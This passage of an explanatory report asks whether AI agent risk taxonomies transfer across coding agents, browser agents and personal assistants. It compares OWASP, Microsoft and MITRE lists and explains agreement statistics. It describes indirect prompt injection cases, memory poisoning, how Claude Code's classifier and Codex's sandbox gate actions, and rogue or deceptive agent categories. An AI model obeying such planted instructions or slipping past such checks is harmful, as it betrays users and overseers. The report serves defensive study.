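# Do risk taxonomies for AI agents transfer across tool ecosystems and products?

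## What is a risk taxonomy for agents, and how do the products it covers differ?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. For example, a chatbot can answer a question about flights, while an agent can also look up the flight, fill in the booking form and pay. Companies now offer agents that write software, operate a web browser or handle a person's messages. Their mistakes are often actions that someone then has to undo.

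A risk taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting the ways agents fail, come under attack or cause harm. Many exist, and most were first developed for one kind of product. Whether their categories apply to another kind depends a good deal on what the products have in common.

### How an agent works

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. On its own it cannot open a file or send an email. The software around the model, called the runtime, gives it tools for such tasks, stores its memory, sets its permissions and determines when a person has to approve a step. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured request, such as the name of a file-reading tool and the location of the file. The runtime carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

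*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent designs, divides an agent into five parts: the model, a memory, a set of tools, a set of checks, and an environment, meaning the files, web pages or accounts in which the agent works. The agent runs in a loop. On each turn, it observes the environment and retrieves relevant memories, and the model uses both to propose an action. If the action passes the checks, the runtime executes it, which changes the environment and the memory, and the next turn begins. For example, an agent asked to repair a failing test might run the test, read the error message, open the file named in the message, edit a line and run the test again. Every action after the first depends on text that the agent read during the task.

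A trajectory is the full record of one run, including its messages, tool calls and results. Safety researchers study whole trajectories because the cause of a failure can come many steps before the damage. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes test cases in which a misleading tool description appears early in the run but does no harm until the agent reaches a sensitive action much later. The last step looks like an ordinary command when viewed on its own.

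Few agents use only tools written by their maker. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to external tools and data. A developer who builds an MCP server for a calendar, for example, can offer it to any agent that supports the standard. A skill is a written procedure that the agent loads when a task calls for it, and a plugin is a package of code that adds tools or connections to the runtime. MCP servers, skills and plugins make up the agent's tool ecosystem, and much of it comes from third parties whom neither the user nor the agent's maker knows.

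### Three kinds of product

Coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, work on software projects. They read and edit source files, run commands in a shell (a text interface for controlling a computer) and install the outside packages a program needs. Much of what they read comes from strangers, including borrowed code, documentation, bug reports, build tool output and search results.

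According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a user's own machine runs by default in a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Its commands can write only to the current workspace and have no network access, and Codex must ask before it edits a file elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. Its web search uses an index of pages that OpenAI maintains, which reduces exposure to hostile text, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. Destructive calls to connected apps and MCP tools always need approval if the tool is labeled as destructive. This safeguard depends on the label being accurate, and the tool's author may have written it.

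Claude Code used to ask users for approval more often. In what Anthropic now calls Manual mode, it stops before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this led to approval fatigue, where people approved so many actions that they stopped reading them. In current versions, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode by default on every plan, though user or organization settings can change that. In auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. By default it blocks many actions, including downloading and running code from the internet, deploying to production and sending sensitive data to outside addresses. Claude Code can still edit files in the working folder and install packages that the project already declares. When Claude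 Code itself sends the classifier a request, it leaves out the results of tool calls, so text on a hostile web page cannot reach the classifier directly. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Codex has a similar automatic reviewer, but the user has to turn it on.

A browser agent works through web pages. OpenAI launched the browser ChatGPT Atlas in October 2025, and says that in agent mode, the agent views pages, clicks and types inside the user's own browser. A sidebar in the same browser reads pages and drafts text, but OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* directs users to agent mode for anything that involves clicking. What the agent can access therefore depends on where the user has logged in. The University of Sydney (2025) warned that the agent can see every open tab. A feature named "browser memories" also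 logs the sites a person visits and what they do there. Any page may contain untrusted content, since strangers can post comments even on reputable sites.

Atlas has limits that a coding agent lacks. Its agent mode cannot run code in the browser, according to an OpenAI help page quoted by Futurism. The agent also pauses for confirmation before sensitive steps, and OpenAI gives a purchase as an example. Users can choose a logged-out mode, in which the agent starts without access to their accounts. Computer-use agents apply the same method to the whole desktop. The model reads a picture of the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard, so it can reach every open program.

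Personal assistants have the widest reach of the three. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people install on their own hardware and talk to through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. It is always on, can do scheduled work with nobody present, and can be extended with plugins from a marketplace called ClawHub. It can run any shell command, read and write files, use the network and, given access to a chat channel, message anyone. By default, it runs commands on the host machine without approval prompts, which OpenClaw's *Security trust model* defends as a deliberate choice for a single trusted operator. Owners can tighten this default. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* lists five levels, from blocking every host command to running them all without ordinary prompts.

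OpenClaw's default settings mainly control who can use the assistant. On most chat channels, an unknown person who messages it receives only a pairing code, according to OpenClaw's *Security*. However, anyone the owner admits shares the agent's full authority over its tools. *Security* summarizes most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

Memory also matters more here. The assistant keeps a file of the user's preferences, a file of long-term facts and a set of daily notes. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes a background process, on by default, that promotes material from the daily notes into long-term memory. A planted sentence that reached long-term memory could steer the agent days later, in a conversation with no visible link to the one in which it arrived. For this or a similar reason, OpenClaw does not promote material from untrusted sources. Codex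 and Claude Code also keep memory files, which OpenClaw can import.

| | Coding agent (Codex, Claude Code) | Browser agent (ChatGPT Atlas) | Personal assistant (OpenClaw) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can touch | Project files, shell, packages; the network with permission | Open tabs, web forms, accounts with an active login | Shell, files, network, chat accounts |
| Untrusted content it reads | Other people's code, build output, search results | Any web page | Messages, email, attachments, web pages |
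| What it remembers | Memory files; Claude Code keeps them by project | Sites visited and activity on them | Preferences, long-term facts, daily notes |
| Who approves, by default | Codex: the user, for steps outside the sandbox. Claude Code: a second model | The user, before sensitive steps such as purchases | Nobody, for commands on the host machine |

The columns overlap in practice. OpenClaw can run Codex sessions, Claude Code can drive the Chrome browser, and Codex can call connected apps. Defaults also change, as Claude Code's did. A comparison by product name therefore goes out of date quickly, and it is safer to compare agents by which tools they can use and who approves that use.

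### Attacks, tests and incidents

All three kinds of product face prompt injection. In the direct form, the attacker writes to the agent and tells it to ignore its instructions or hand over a file. In the indirect form, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Fortune (2025) gave the example of invisible text on a web page that tells an agent to share the user's emails or drain a bank account. Researchers at Brave, a rival browser company, showed that Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, would carry out malicious instructions hidden in a public Reddit post once a user directed it to the post. Indirect injection requires no access to the victim, so restricting who may message an agent solves only part of the problem. OpenAI has written that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

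Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before hostile attackers do. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reported that OpenAI's internal testing of Atlas found a new class of prompt injection attacks, and that the company responded with a retrained model and stronger safeguards. Results depend heavily on the rules of the exercise. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a 2026 public contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 agent scenarios, in which 0.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. But an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it from the user, so the figures exclude every case where the agent carried out the action and disclosed it. The same page warns of success rates above 80% against leading defenses once human attackers adapt to them.

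An incident report describes something that went wrong with an agent in real use, including the agent's task, its actions and the resulting damage. Red teaming, by contrast, finds failures that could happen. Incident reports exist only where somebody noticed the problem and decided to publish, and their detail depends on which records survive. For example, Codex can export a log of approval decisions and tool results, but OpenAI leaves that export off by default.

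### The parts of a taxonomy and its uses

Suppose a person asks an assistant to pay the plumber. A fraudster has sent that person an email claiming, in white text, that the plumber's bank details have changed. The assistant reads it and sends the money to the new account. The risk source, where the danger entered, is the email. The failure mode, what the agent did wrong, is obeying an instruction that did not come from the user. The harm, the resulting damage in the world, is the lost money. Risk source, failure mode and harm are each a dimension, a top-level question used to classify every case. A category is a label at the most specific level of a taxonomy. For example, "indirect prompt injection" could be a category of risk source and "financial loss" a category of harm.

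Suppose instead that there is no fraudster, and the assistant misreads one digit of the account number and pays a stranger. The harm is the same, but the risk source is the model's own reasoning, and the failure mode is a wrong value in an otherwise correct payment. A filter for hostile emails would not prevent this error, and a list with a single heading for lost money would group the two cases together. Yang and colleagues classify cases along these three dimensions, while other taxonomies use different ones.

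The simplest use of a taxonomy is to name incidents, so that two companies can tell whether they have seen the same thing. Some products already name incidents as they run. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent usually receives the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration" (moving data somewhere it should not go). The optional reviewer in Codex also checks for data exfiltration, as well as credential probing, lasting damage to security settings and destructive actions. Even when they share a label, companies may define the category differently.

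Taxonomies also determine what testers test. Yang and colleagues use theirs to specify which risks the test set has to cover, and a program then generates safe and unsafe trajectories to match. A risk without a category gets a test case only by accident. The gap can then spread to guard models, which are separate models that read a trajectory and judge whether it is safe, because developers train them on labeled examples. Those examples may not include a poisoned memory file, for instance, though the guard model may still catch one.

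Comparing products is harder because their makers disagree about what counts as a fault. OpenAI shipped a security update for Atlas in response to new prompt injection attacks. OpenClaw's developers take no action on reports that demonstrate prompt injection but no bypass of its access rules or sandbox. They assume that attackers can manipulate the model, and they try to limit the damage by other means. Both positions are defensible, but a count of acknowledged vulnerabilities would make the two products look different even if the same attack worked equally well on each. A taxonomy avoids this problem if it records what the agent did, whether or not its maker considers that a fault.

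All four uses depend on the categories fitting the product. A company that tests a new product against an old list will find only the risks on that list. For example, a team might have a sensible list for a browser agent that covers hidden text on pages, unwanted purchases and data leaking between tabs. If the team uses that list to test a personal assistant, it will check web pages and purchases. It will probably not check whether the assistant confuses two people who write to it, sends a private reply to the wrong chat or installs a compromised skill, so the assistant may pass despite these faults. Yang and colleagues had to add categories for risks of this kind when they applied their general list to OpenClaw. The problem was less visible with Codex, where many of the old labels still applied, but the team had to redefine "improper tool use" for a shell.

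## What would count as transfer, and how can it be measured?

Yang and colleagues had to change their general list for both OpenClaw and Codex. Whether the list still transferred depends on what "transfer" means. Saying that a taxonomy transfers may mean that new cases fit its categories (coverage), that different people label those cases alike (agreement), that a label means the same thing in both settings (meaning), that the categories occur in similar proportions (frequency), or that tests and defenses organized by the categories still work (use).

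Meeting the usual criteria for a good taxonomy does not establish that it transfers. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* (2025) lists seven criteria, including comprehensiveness, which is the ability to categorize everything in the taxonomy's own target domain. A risk taxonomy for browser agents could meet that criterion without ever having been tried on another product. Many taxonomies get even less scrutiny. *Introducing an Evaluation Method for Taxonomies* (Kaplan, Kühn and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier survey of software engineering taxonomies, in which about a third had no validation and nearly half had only an illustration of their usefulness.

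### How one claim can hold while another fails

Coverage is the easiest to calculate:

coverage = cases that fit an existing category without forcing ÷ all cases examined

Suppose a team collects 200 failures of a personal assistant and sorts them with a taxonomy written for browser agents. If 170 fit one of its categories, coverage is 170/200 = 0.85.

Anyone can raise this figure by making the categories wider. A taxonomy whose only category is "unsafe action" covers every failure of every agent, but a tester learns nothing from it about what to test. Kaplan and colleagues therefore pair their version of coverage with a measure called lucidity, the share of categories that never lump together two distinct features of the same case. If an agent obeys a planted instruction and later deletes the wrong folder, both faults fall under "unsafe action", so the one-category taxonomy has a lucidity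 of zero. They also check for the opposite problem, where several narrow categories fit the same feature.

Low coverage can mislead too. Earlier researchers defined coverage as the share of items placed in a specific category rather than in "Other". *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) deliberately does not report it, because the software engineering data contained noise that belonged in "Other". A set of agent trajectories will also contain runs that stopped because a website was down, and these should not count against a risk taxonomy.

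A taxonomy can cover every case and still leave labelers disagreeing about which category to use. For example, an assistant might read a planted note in its memory file and send its owner's contacts to a stranger. One labeler might call this indirect prompt injection, another memory poisoning, and a third data exfiltration. All three categories fit, and the labelers might have agreed if the taxonomy had separate dimensions for risk source and harm.

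Labelers can also agree perfectly on a label whose meaning has changed. Suppose a category for browser agents defines "unauthorized action" as any consequential step taken without the user's confirmation. Two people applying that definition to OpenClaw could agree on every command and flag nearly all of them, but their labels would only reflect that OpenClaw runs commands without approval by default. Kaplan and colleagues separate reliability from correctness for this reason, and recommend comparing users' labels with a reference set that experts have labeled.

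A risk category can keep the same definition across products even if its frequency changes. For example, data exfiltration might account for 5% of a coding agent's failures and 30% of a personal assistant's. The taxonomy would still be sound, but a company that set the assistant's testing priorities using the coding agent's percentages would spend too little of its budget on exfiltration. These percentages also depend on how people gathered the cases, since red-team results cover only what the testers chose to attack.

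A taxonomy's usefulness is partly independent of whether its categories make sense for a new product and whether labelers apply them consistently. Indirect prompt injection makes sense as a category for a personal assistant, but a filter that defends against it by looking for invisible text on web pages does nothing about a planted instruction that arrives in plain words over WhatsApp. A rule that the user must confirm every payment to a new account would help against both the fraudulent plumber's email and the mistyped account number, even if two labelers could never agree on what to call either case.

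### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases to which two people give the same label. It makes rare categories look easy, because two people who almost always answer "no" will almost always agree. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the raw agreement. Pₑ is the agreement the two people would reach if each assigned labels at random but used every label as often as before. Kappa is 1 when they agree on everything and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance.

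Suppose two people read 100 failures from each of two products and decide whether each failure was a prompt injection.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer "injection" | 45 | 85 |
| Both answer "not injection" | 45 | 5 |
| They disagree (evenly split) | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

With product A, each person answers "injection" half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. With product B, each answers "injection" 90% of the time, so chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.08/0.18 = 0.44. On a common scale that Kaplan and colleagues quote, agreement has dropped from "substantial" to "moderate". Yet the two people disagreed about ten cases both times, and only the mix of cases changed.

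The lower figure still shows that the two people are poor at picking out the uncommon answer. For product B, at least one of them answered "not injection" in 15 cases, but both did so in only five. The drop is not evidence that the definition became vaguer when it moved from A to B, though a reader interested in transfer might take it that way.

Real data show the same effect. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who agreed on a yes-or-no judgment for 53 of 60 eyes. Nearly all their shared answers were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. Rebalancing the data without changing the number of agreements raised kappa to 0.77. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), labelers who had both transcripts and extracted signals agreed 93% of the time about a pattern called "the drift", with a kappa of 0.32. They agreed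 less often about "the confidence trap", 88% of the time, but kappa was higher, at 0.70. If both labelers used each label about equally often, these figures imply that "the drift" applied to roughly one case in twenty and "the confidence trap" to about a quarter of them.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, stays close to the raw agreement when a category is very common. For the two products above, AC1 would be 0.80 and 0.88, so agreement would appear to improve on product B. Since the choice of coefficient can reverse the conclusion, a study of transfer should report the raw agreement and the frequency of each category alongside any coefficient.

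### Comparing two lists

Researchers often have two taxonomies, each written for its own product, and no common set of cases. They can then measure how far the lists overlap. Jaccard overlap is

J = categories in both lists ÷ categories in either list

If two taxonomies have ten categories each and share four, they contain 16 different categories in total, so J = 4/16 = 0.25. Differences in length also lower J. If a taxonomy of 30 categories includes all ten categories of another, J is only 10/30 = 0.33.

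The overlap also depends on who decides whether two categories are the same. Aviation safety has a category called crew resource management, which *An integrated analysis method for critical human factors and paths*, a paper on chemical storage accidents, treats as essentially communication and coordination. A program that compared names would miss this match. Suppose that three of the six unmatched categories in each ten-item list are the same ideas under different names. The lists would then share seven categories out of 13, and the overlap would rise from 0.25 to 0.54. Comparing names can also produce false matches, since two companies can both write "data exfiltration" and mean different things. A safer method is to have people label one set of cases with both taxonomies and see which categories they assign to the same cases.

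Even with careful matching, two teams that study different products may produce different lists either because the products fail differently or because any two teams would divide the subject differently. One way to separate these explanations is to have two teams independently write taxonomies of the same system from the same trajectories, then measure the overlap. If teams studying the same coding agent reach only 0.30, an overlap of 0.25 between a coding agent and a browser agent is almost no evidence that the products fail differently. Differences between the products probably account for much of the gap if the same-system overlap is 0.80.

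Nakashima and colleagues came close to this control, but in software engineering and with language models as the second team. They took the data behind eight taxonomies that human researchers had written and had the models build new taxonomies from it. They then measured how much of each human taxonomy reappeared, allowing for differences in wording. Average scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.90, where 1 would mean that every human category had a counterpart. The measure ignores extra categories that the models added, so a Jaccard score could be much lower. Some mismatch between lists is therefore normal even when the underlying cases are identical.

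### A precedent from aviation

Accident investigators have faced the transfer problem for decades. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts the human causes of accidents into four levels: unsafe acts, such as errors and violations; the conditions behind them, such as fatigue or poor teamwork; unsafe supervision; and organizational influences. Wiegmann and Shappell developed it for the US Navy and Marine Corps, then tested it unchanged on civilian flying in *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2001). They used 119 accidents involving US airlines and commuter carriers between 1990 and 1996, for which official investigators had recorded 319 human causes. A psychologist and a commercial pilot separately coded each cause.

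All 319 causes fit HFACS, but none fell under organizational climate or personal readiness, and few accidents had any supervisory cause. Wiegmann and Shappell suggested that such causes might matter less in commercial aviation or that investigators might rarely look for them, but the records are not enough to tell which. Because the coders worked only from causes already on file, the perfect fit means only that HFACS could classify what investigators write down. An agent taxonomy tested on published incident reports would have the same limitation.

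Agreement between coders was lower than coverage, with a kappa of 0.71, whereas some military studies had found nearly complete agreement. One possible reason was that the civilian files had less detail. Wiegmann and Shappell also suspected that the definitions and examples were too specific to military flying, and noted that agreement improved when coders received civilian examples and checklists. The frequency of causes also differed between types of carrier. Poor crew coordination contributed to 40.9% of accidents at carriers operating under the rules for larger airlines, but 22.7% at those under the commuter rules.

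Railroads required more changes. Reinach and Viale (2006), in *Application of a human error framework to conduct train accident/incident investigations*, adapted HFACS for US switching yards before coding anything. They added a fifth level for outside factors, such as regulation and economic pressure, and new categories for sabotage and for rule-breaking by senior management. They also renamed "violations" to "contraventions" to preserve the category's meaning, because railroad staff associated the old word strictly with operating and safety rules.

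*Application of Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to UK rail*, a later study by Madigan, Golightly and Madders, tested the system on minor incidents on British railroads, such as trains that passed a red signal or missed a station. Of the 228 causes, 18 fit neither the physical nor the technological environment category, for example an unusual sequence of signals or a sudden change of route. The team created a category called "operational environment" for these. Coverage before the change was 210/228, or about 0.92.

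| | US commercial aviation (Wiegmann and Shappell) | US rail yards (Reinach and Viale) | British rail (Madigan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the categories | None | From 19 to 23 | One added |
| Material | 119 accidents, 319 causes | 6 accidents, 36 probable causes | 74 reports, 228 causes |
| Fit before those changes | 319 of 319 | No test; the changes came first | 210 of 228 |
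| Agreement | Kappa 0.71 | No figure; two researchers worked together | 69% to 100% by category, without correction for chance |

Coders in the British study agreed least on "adverse mental state", which they found in 85% of reports. The category was so broad that Madigan and colleagues split it into five themes, including work-related distraction and false expectations about what would happen next. Crew resource management appeared in only 8% of reports, probably because train drivers mostly work alone. The category still made sense, but Madigan and colleagues warned against simply importing training programs from aviation.

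They also avoided kappa, following an argument that coders who are trying to find the same causes do not agree by chance. However, raw agreement can be high simply because a category never occurs. It reached 100% for sabotage, which did not occur in any report.

Researchers still disagree about how reliable HFACS is. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed the published studies and concluded that most had found acceptable agreement. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, replied that the overall figures hid poor agreement on individual causes, because coders scored highly for rejecting codes that obviously did not apply. Burnham added that the Air Force had stopped coding its minor ground accidents because the Defense Department's version was unreliable. Shappell responded by blaming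 the 147 detailed codes that the department had added beneath the main categories, describing them as specific to each kind of operation. That defense does not cover the low consensus that *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011) found among both air traffic controllers and human factors specialists.

Two of the three reviewers had developed HFACS, so their conclusion deserves some caution. Still, both sides of the dispute agree that the detailed codes performed badly. The review also found higher agreement where users had made fewer changes to the original framework. This is a problem for anyone adapting a taxonomy, because they may need to add categories for coverage. The civilian aviation results suggest trying an easier step first, keeping the categories and rewriting the examples.

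### An ideal test

To test an agent taxonomy well, a team would fix its categories, definitions and rules for what falls outside it before anyone looked at the new cases. Reinach and Viale's changes may have been sensible, but because they made them first, nobody can say how well the original taxonomy would have done.

The test would need at least two products of each kind, for example two coding agents and two personal assistants. With only one of each, a quirk of one product could be mistaken for a difference between kinds. Where possible, all the products should run the same model, so that differences come from the runtime and its tools.

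A random sample of trajectories from ordinary use, collected the same way for every product, would measure coverage and frequency. Its size matters because even if 300 independent cases all fit the taxonomy, the true share of misfits could be as high as about 1%, by the usual 95% bound of 3 divided by the number of cases. A random sample will contain few examples of rare categories, so agreement should be measured on a second sample with equal numbers from each category. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (*Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*) gave 125 safety professionals 95 real accident causes to classify, five for each of the 19 categories. The same design would remove most of the distortion in kappa that arises when products differ in their mix of categories.

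At least three people who had no part in writing the taxonomy would label every case independently, and the same people would label all the products. Fresh labelers matter because agreement usually improves with practice and discussion. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), for instance, the reported kappa of 0.85 came from the fifth round of checks. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), in which three people labeled 536 cases, is a good model for reporting because it gives confidence intervals for agreement and identifies the category with the lowest agreement, at 0.374.

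To test meaning, specialists who know how each product's permissions and tools work would label a subset of cases as a reference. Comparing the labelers' answers with this reference could reveal errors even where the labelers agree. The specialists would also review pairs of cases from different products that had received the same label and judge whether the agent had made the same mistake in both. Two other teams would each write a taxonomy from scratch for the same new product, using the same trajectories. The overlap between their taxonomies would serve as the naming control.

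Testing whether a taxonomy is useful for a new product requires a baseline. One group of testers would use the taxonomy to plan attacks on the product, while a second group with equal skill, time and computing power would work without it. Researchers would then count the serious failures each group found, including any that fit no category. In a similar trial, they could take a defense built for one category on a coding agent, turn it on in a personal assistant, and measure both the harm it prevents and the legitimate tasks it blocks.

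The team would publish the five results separately, since an average could hide a category that everyone applies consistently but wrongly. The team could then revise the taxonomy, but it would have to test the new version on trajectories it had not used to revise it.

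## What do the published taxonomies classify, and do they agree?

The main general-purpose risk taxonomies for AI agents come from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit known for its top-ten lists of software risks), Microsoft, and MITRE (a US nonprofit research organization). Their taxonomies all cover agents that obey hidden instructions. They agree much less on how to classify the resulting damage, and least on how to classify an agent that goes wrong without an attacker.

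### Where the lists come from

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications covers any software built on a large language model (LLM), whether or not it is an agent. OWASP published the third version on August 4, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the ranking: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources), misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the databases an application searches for relevant text), and improper output handling.

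OWASP (2026) weighed the judgment of hundreds of experts against thousands of real incidents, and the two did not always match. Prompt injection kept first place although relatively few recorded incidents involve it. The experts could still be right, since investigators may seldom trace a leak back to a hidden instruction. According to Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, expert judgment and the incident data agreed most clearly on excessive agency, where an application has more power or freedom than its task requires.

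OWASP also has two lists specifically for agents. One of them, *Agentic AI* (2025), sets out 17 threats, numbered T1 to T17. The working group identified threats using a reference design of an agent, with its model, tools and memory. It also drew on earlier government, academic and industry work, and left general software threats to other OWASP guides.

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) condensed its guidance into the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with help from more than 100 experts. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario), introduces the entries as responses to real events but names an incident for only six of the ten.

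| Entry | What goes wrong | Incident named |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent | EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent turns a legitimate tool to a destructive end | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act beyond its intended scope | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component that the agent picks up as it runs | GitHub MCP exploit |
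| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run hostile code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted text changes the agent's behavior long afterward | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect a group of agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems and grows | None |
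| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action | None |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent hides what it does or acts on its own initiative | Replit |

Microsoft's AI Red Team published its first taxonomy, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues), in April 2025. It describes 27 failure modes. Microsoft says the evidence came from red teaming its own agents, consulting teams across the company and interviewing outside developers. Some failure modes are forecasts, because the team also considered systems that developers expected to build later. The taxonomy separates security failures from safety failures, which harm users or society. It also separates failures unique to agents from those already seen in other AI systems. Microsoft revised the taxonomy in 2026 and described the revision in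 *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*.

MITRE ATLAS, which is unrelated to OpenAI's Atlas browser, is a much larger catalog of ways to attack AI systems. It grew out of a list that Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organizations wrote in 2020. It classifies techniques, the methods attackers use, and groups them by tactic, the attacker's aim at each stage. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counted 16 tactics and 84 techniques in November 2025. In October 2025, MITRE and Zenity had added 14 techniques and sub-techniques specific to agents.

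The ATLAS catalog now changes quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies from the work phase that ended in April 2026. MITRE has also moved to monthly releases. A study that tests whether ATLAS transfers to a new product therefore has to name the version it used so that others can repeat the test.

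The people who made these lists worked together, so shared categories may reflect shared authorship as well as a common pattern in how agents fail, which makes agreement between the lists weaker evidence of such a pattern. Pete Bryan, who led Microsoft's taxonomy, sat on the expert board that reviewed OWASP's agentic top ten. So did Bargury, whose company helped write the ATLAS agent techniques. Microsoft's taxonomy also refers to OWASP's threats document, according to Sotiropoulos and colleagues.

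### Attacks, weaknesses, failures and harms

ATLAS is the most consistent in what it classifies, since every technique is something an attacker does. OWASP's lists mix several kinds of entries. In the LLM list, prompt injection is an attack, improper output handling is a software weakness, and sensitive information disclosure is a harm. In the agentic list, "supply chain vulnerabilities" describes a weakness, and "cascading failures" describes how damage spreads.

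Microsoft's list also mixes different kinds of item, despite its title. "Incorrect permissions" is a fault that exists before anyone uses the agent, and "cross-domain prompt injection", Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection, is a method of attack. However, Bryan and colleagues list the consequences separately, as eight effects such as incorrect decisions and harm to the user. A tester can therefore record both a cause and an effect, as Yang and colleagues' three dimensions also allow.

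The table below matches entries whose published definitions describe roughly the same problem. "Partly" marks a loose match. A dash means an entry has no close counterpart. In the ATLAS column, however, it means only that MITRE's October 2025 update for agents didn't add one, and older techniques may still apply. The ATLAS names come from MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), except for two techniques added in February 2026, whose names come from Vectra AI.

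| Agentic Top 10 | OWASP threats | LLM Top 10 (2026) | Microsoft (2025) | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Goal hijack | T6 Intent breaking and goal manipulation | Prompt injection | Cross-domain prompt injection | LLM Prompt Injection |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | T2 Tool misuse | Excessive agency (partly) | — (but an effect, "agent action abuse") | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege | T3 Privilege compromise; T9 Identity spoofing | Excessive agency (partly) | Incorrect permissions | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration |
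| ASI04 Supply chain | T17 Supply chain compromise | Supply chain risks | Tool compromise | Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool |
| ASI05 Code execution | T11 Unexpected code attacks | Improper output handling (partly) | Insufficient isolation (partly) | Escape to Host (partly) |
| ASI06 Memory and context | T1 Memory poisoning | Data and model poisoning; vector and embedding weaknesses (both partly) | Memory poisoning; knowledge base poisoning | AI Agent Context Poisoning |
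| ASI07 Inter-agent messages | T12 Communication poisoning; T14 Human attacks on multi-agent systems; T16 Protocol abuse | — | Agent impersonation; agent flow manipulation (both partly) | — |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | T5 Cascading hallucinations (partly) | Misinformation (partly) | Hallucinations (partly) | — |
| ASI09 Human trust | T10 Overwhelming the human reviewer; T15 Human manipulation | — | Human-in-the-loop bypass | — |
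| ASI10 Rogue agents | T7 Misaligned and deceptive behaviors; T13 Rogue agents | Excessive agency (partly) | Agent compromise; excessive agency (both partly) | — |
| — | T4 Resource overload | Unbounded consumption | Resource exhaustion | — |
| — | T8 Untraceability | — | Insufficient transparency and accountability | — |
| — | — | Sensitive information disclosure | Loss of data provenance (partly) | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
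| — | — | Hidden context exposure | — | Discover AI Agent Configuration |
| — | — | — | Bias amplification; misinterpretation of instructions | — |

The lists agree most on prompt injection, the supply chain and memory poisoning. Three lists have an entry for exhausting an agent's computing resources, but OWASP's agentic top ten has no separate entry for it. Leaking private data has an entry in the LLM list but not in either of OWASP's agent lists, which classify a leak as the result of some other threat.

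OWASP's top-ten lists for LLM applications and for agents share only one risk by name, supply chain, which gives a Jaccard overlap of 1/19, or 0.05. Three more pairs of risks have related meanings: goal hijack and prompt injection, tool misuse and excessive agency, and memory poisoning and data poisoning. Counting them raises the overlap to 4/16, or 0.25. Adding two looser pairs, code execution with output handling and cascading failures with misinformation, raises it to 6/14, or 0.43. The overlap is therefore less than half even on the loosest count, but part of the difference is deliberate, because OWASP wrote the agentic list to go deeper than the LLM list.

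### One leak in five lists

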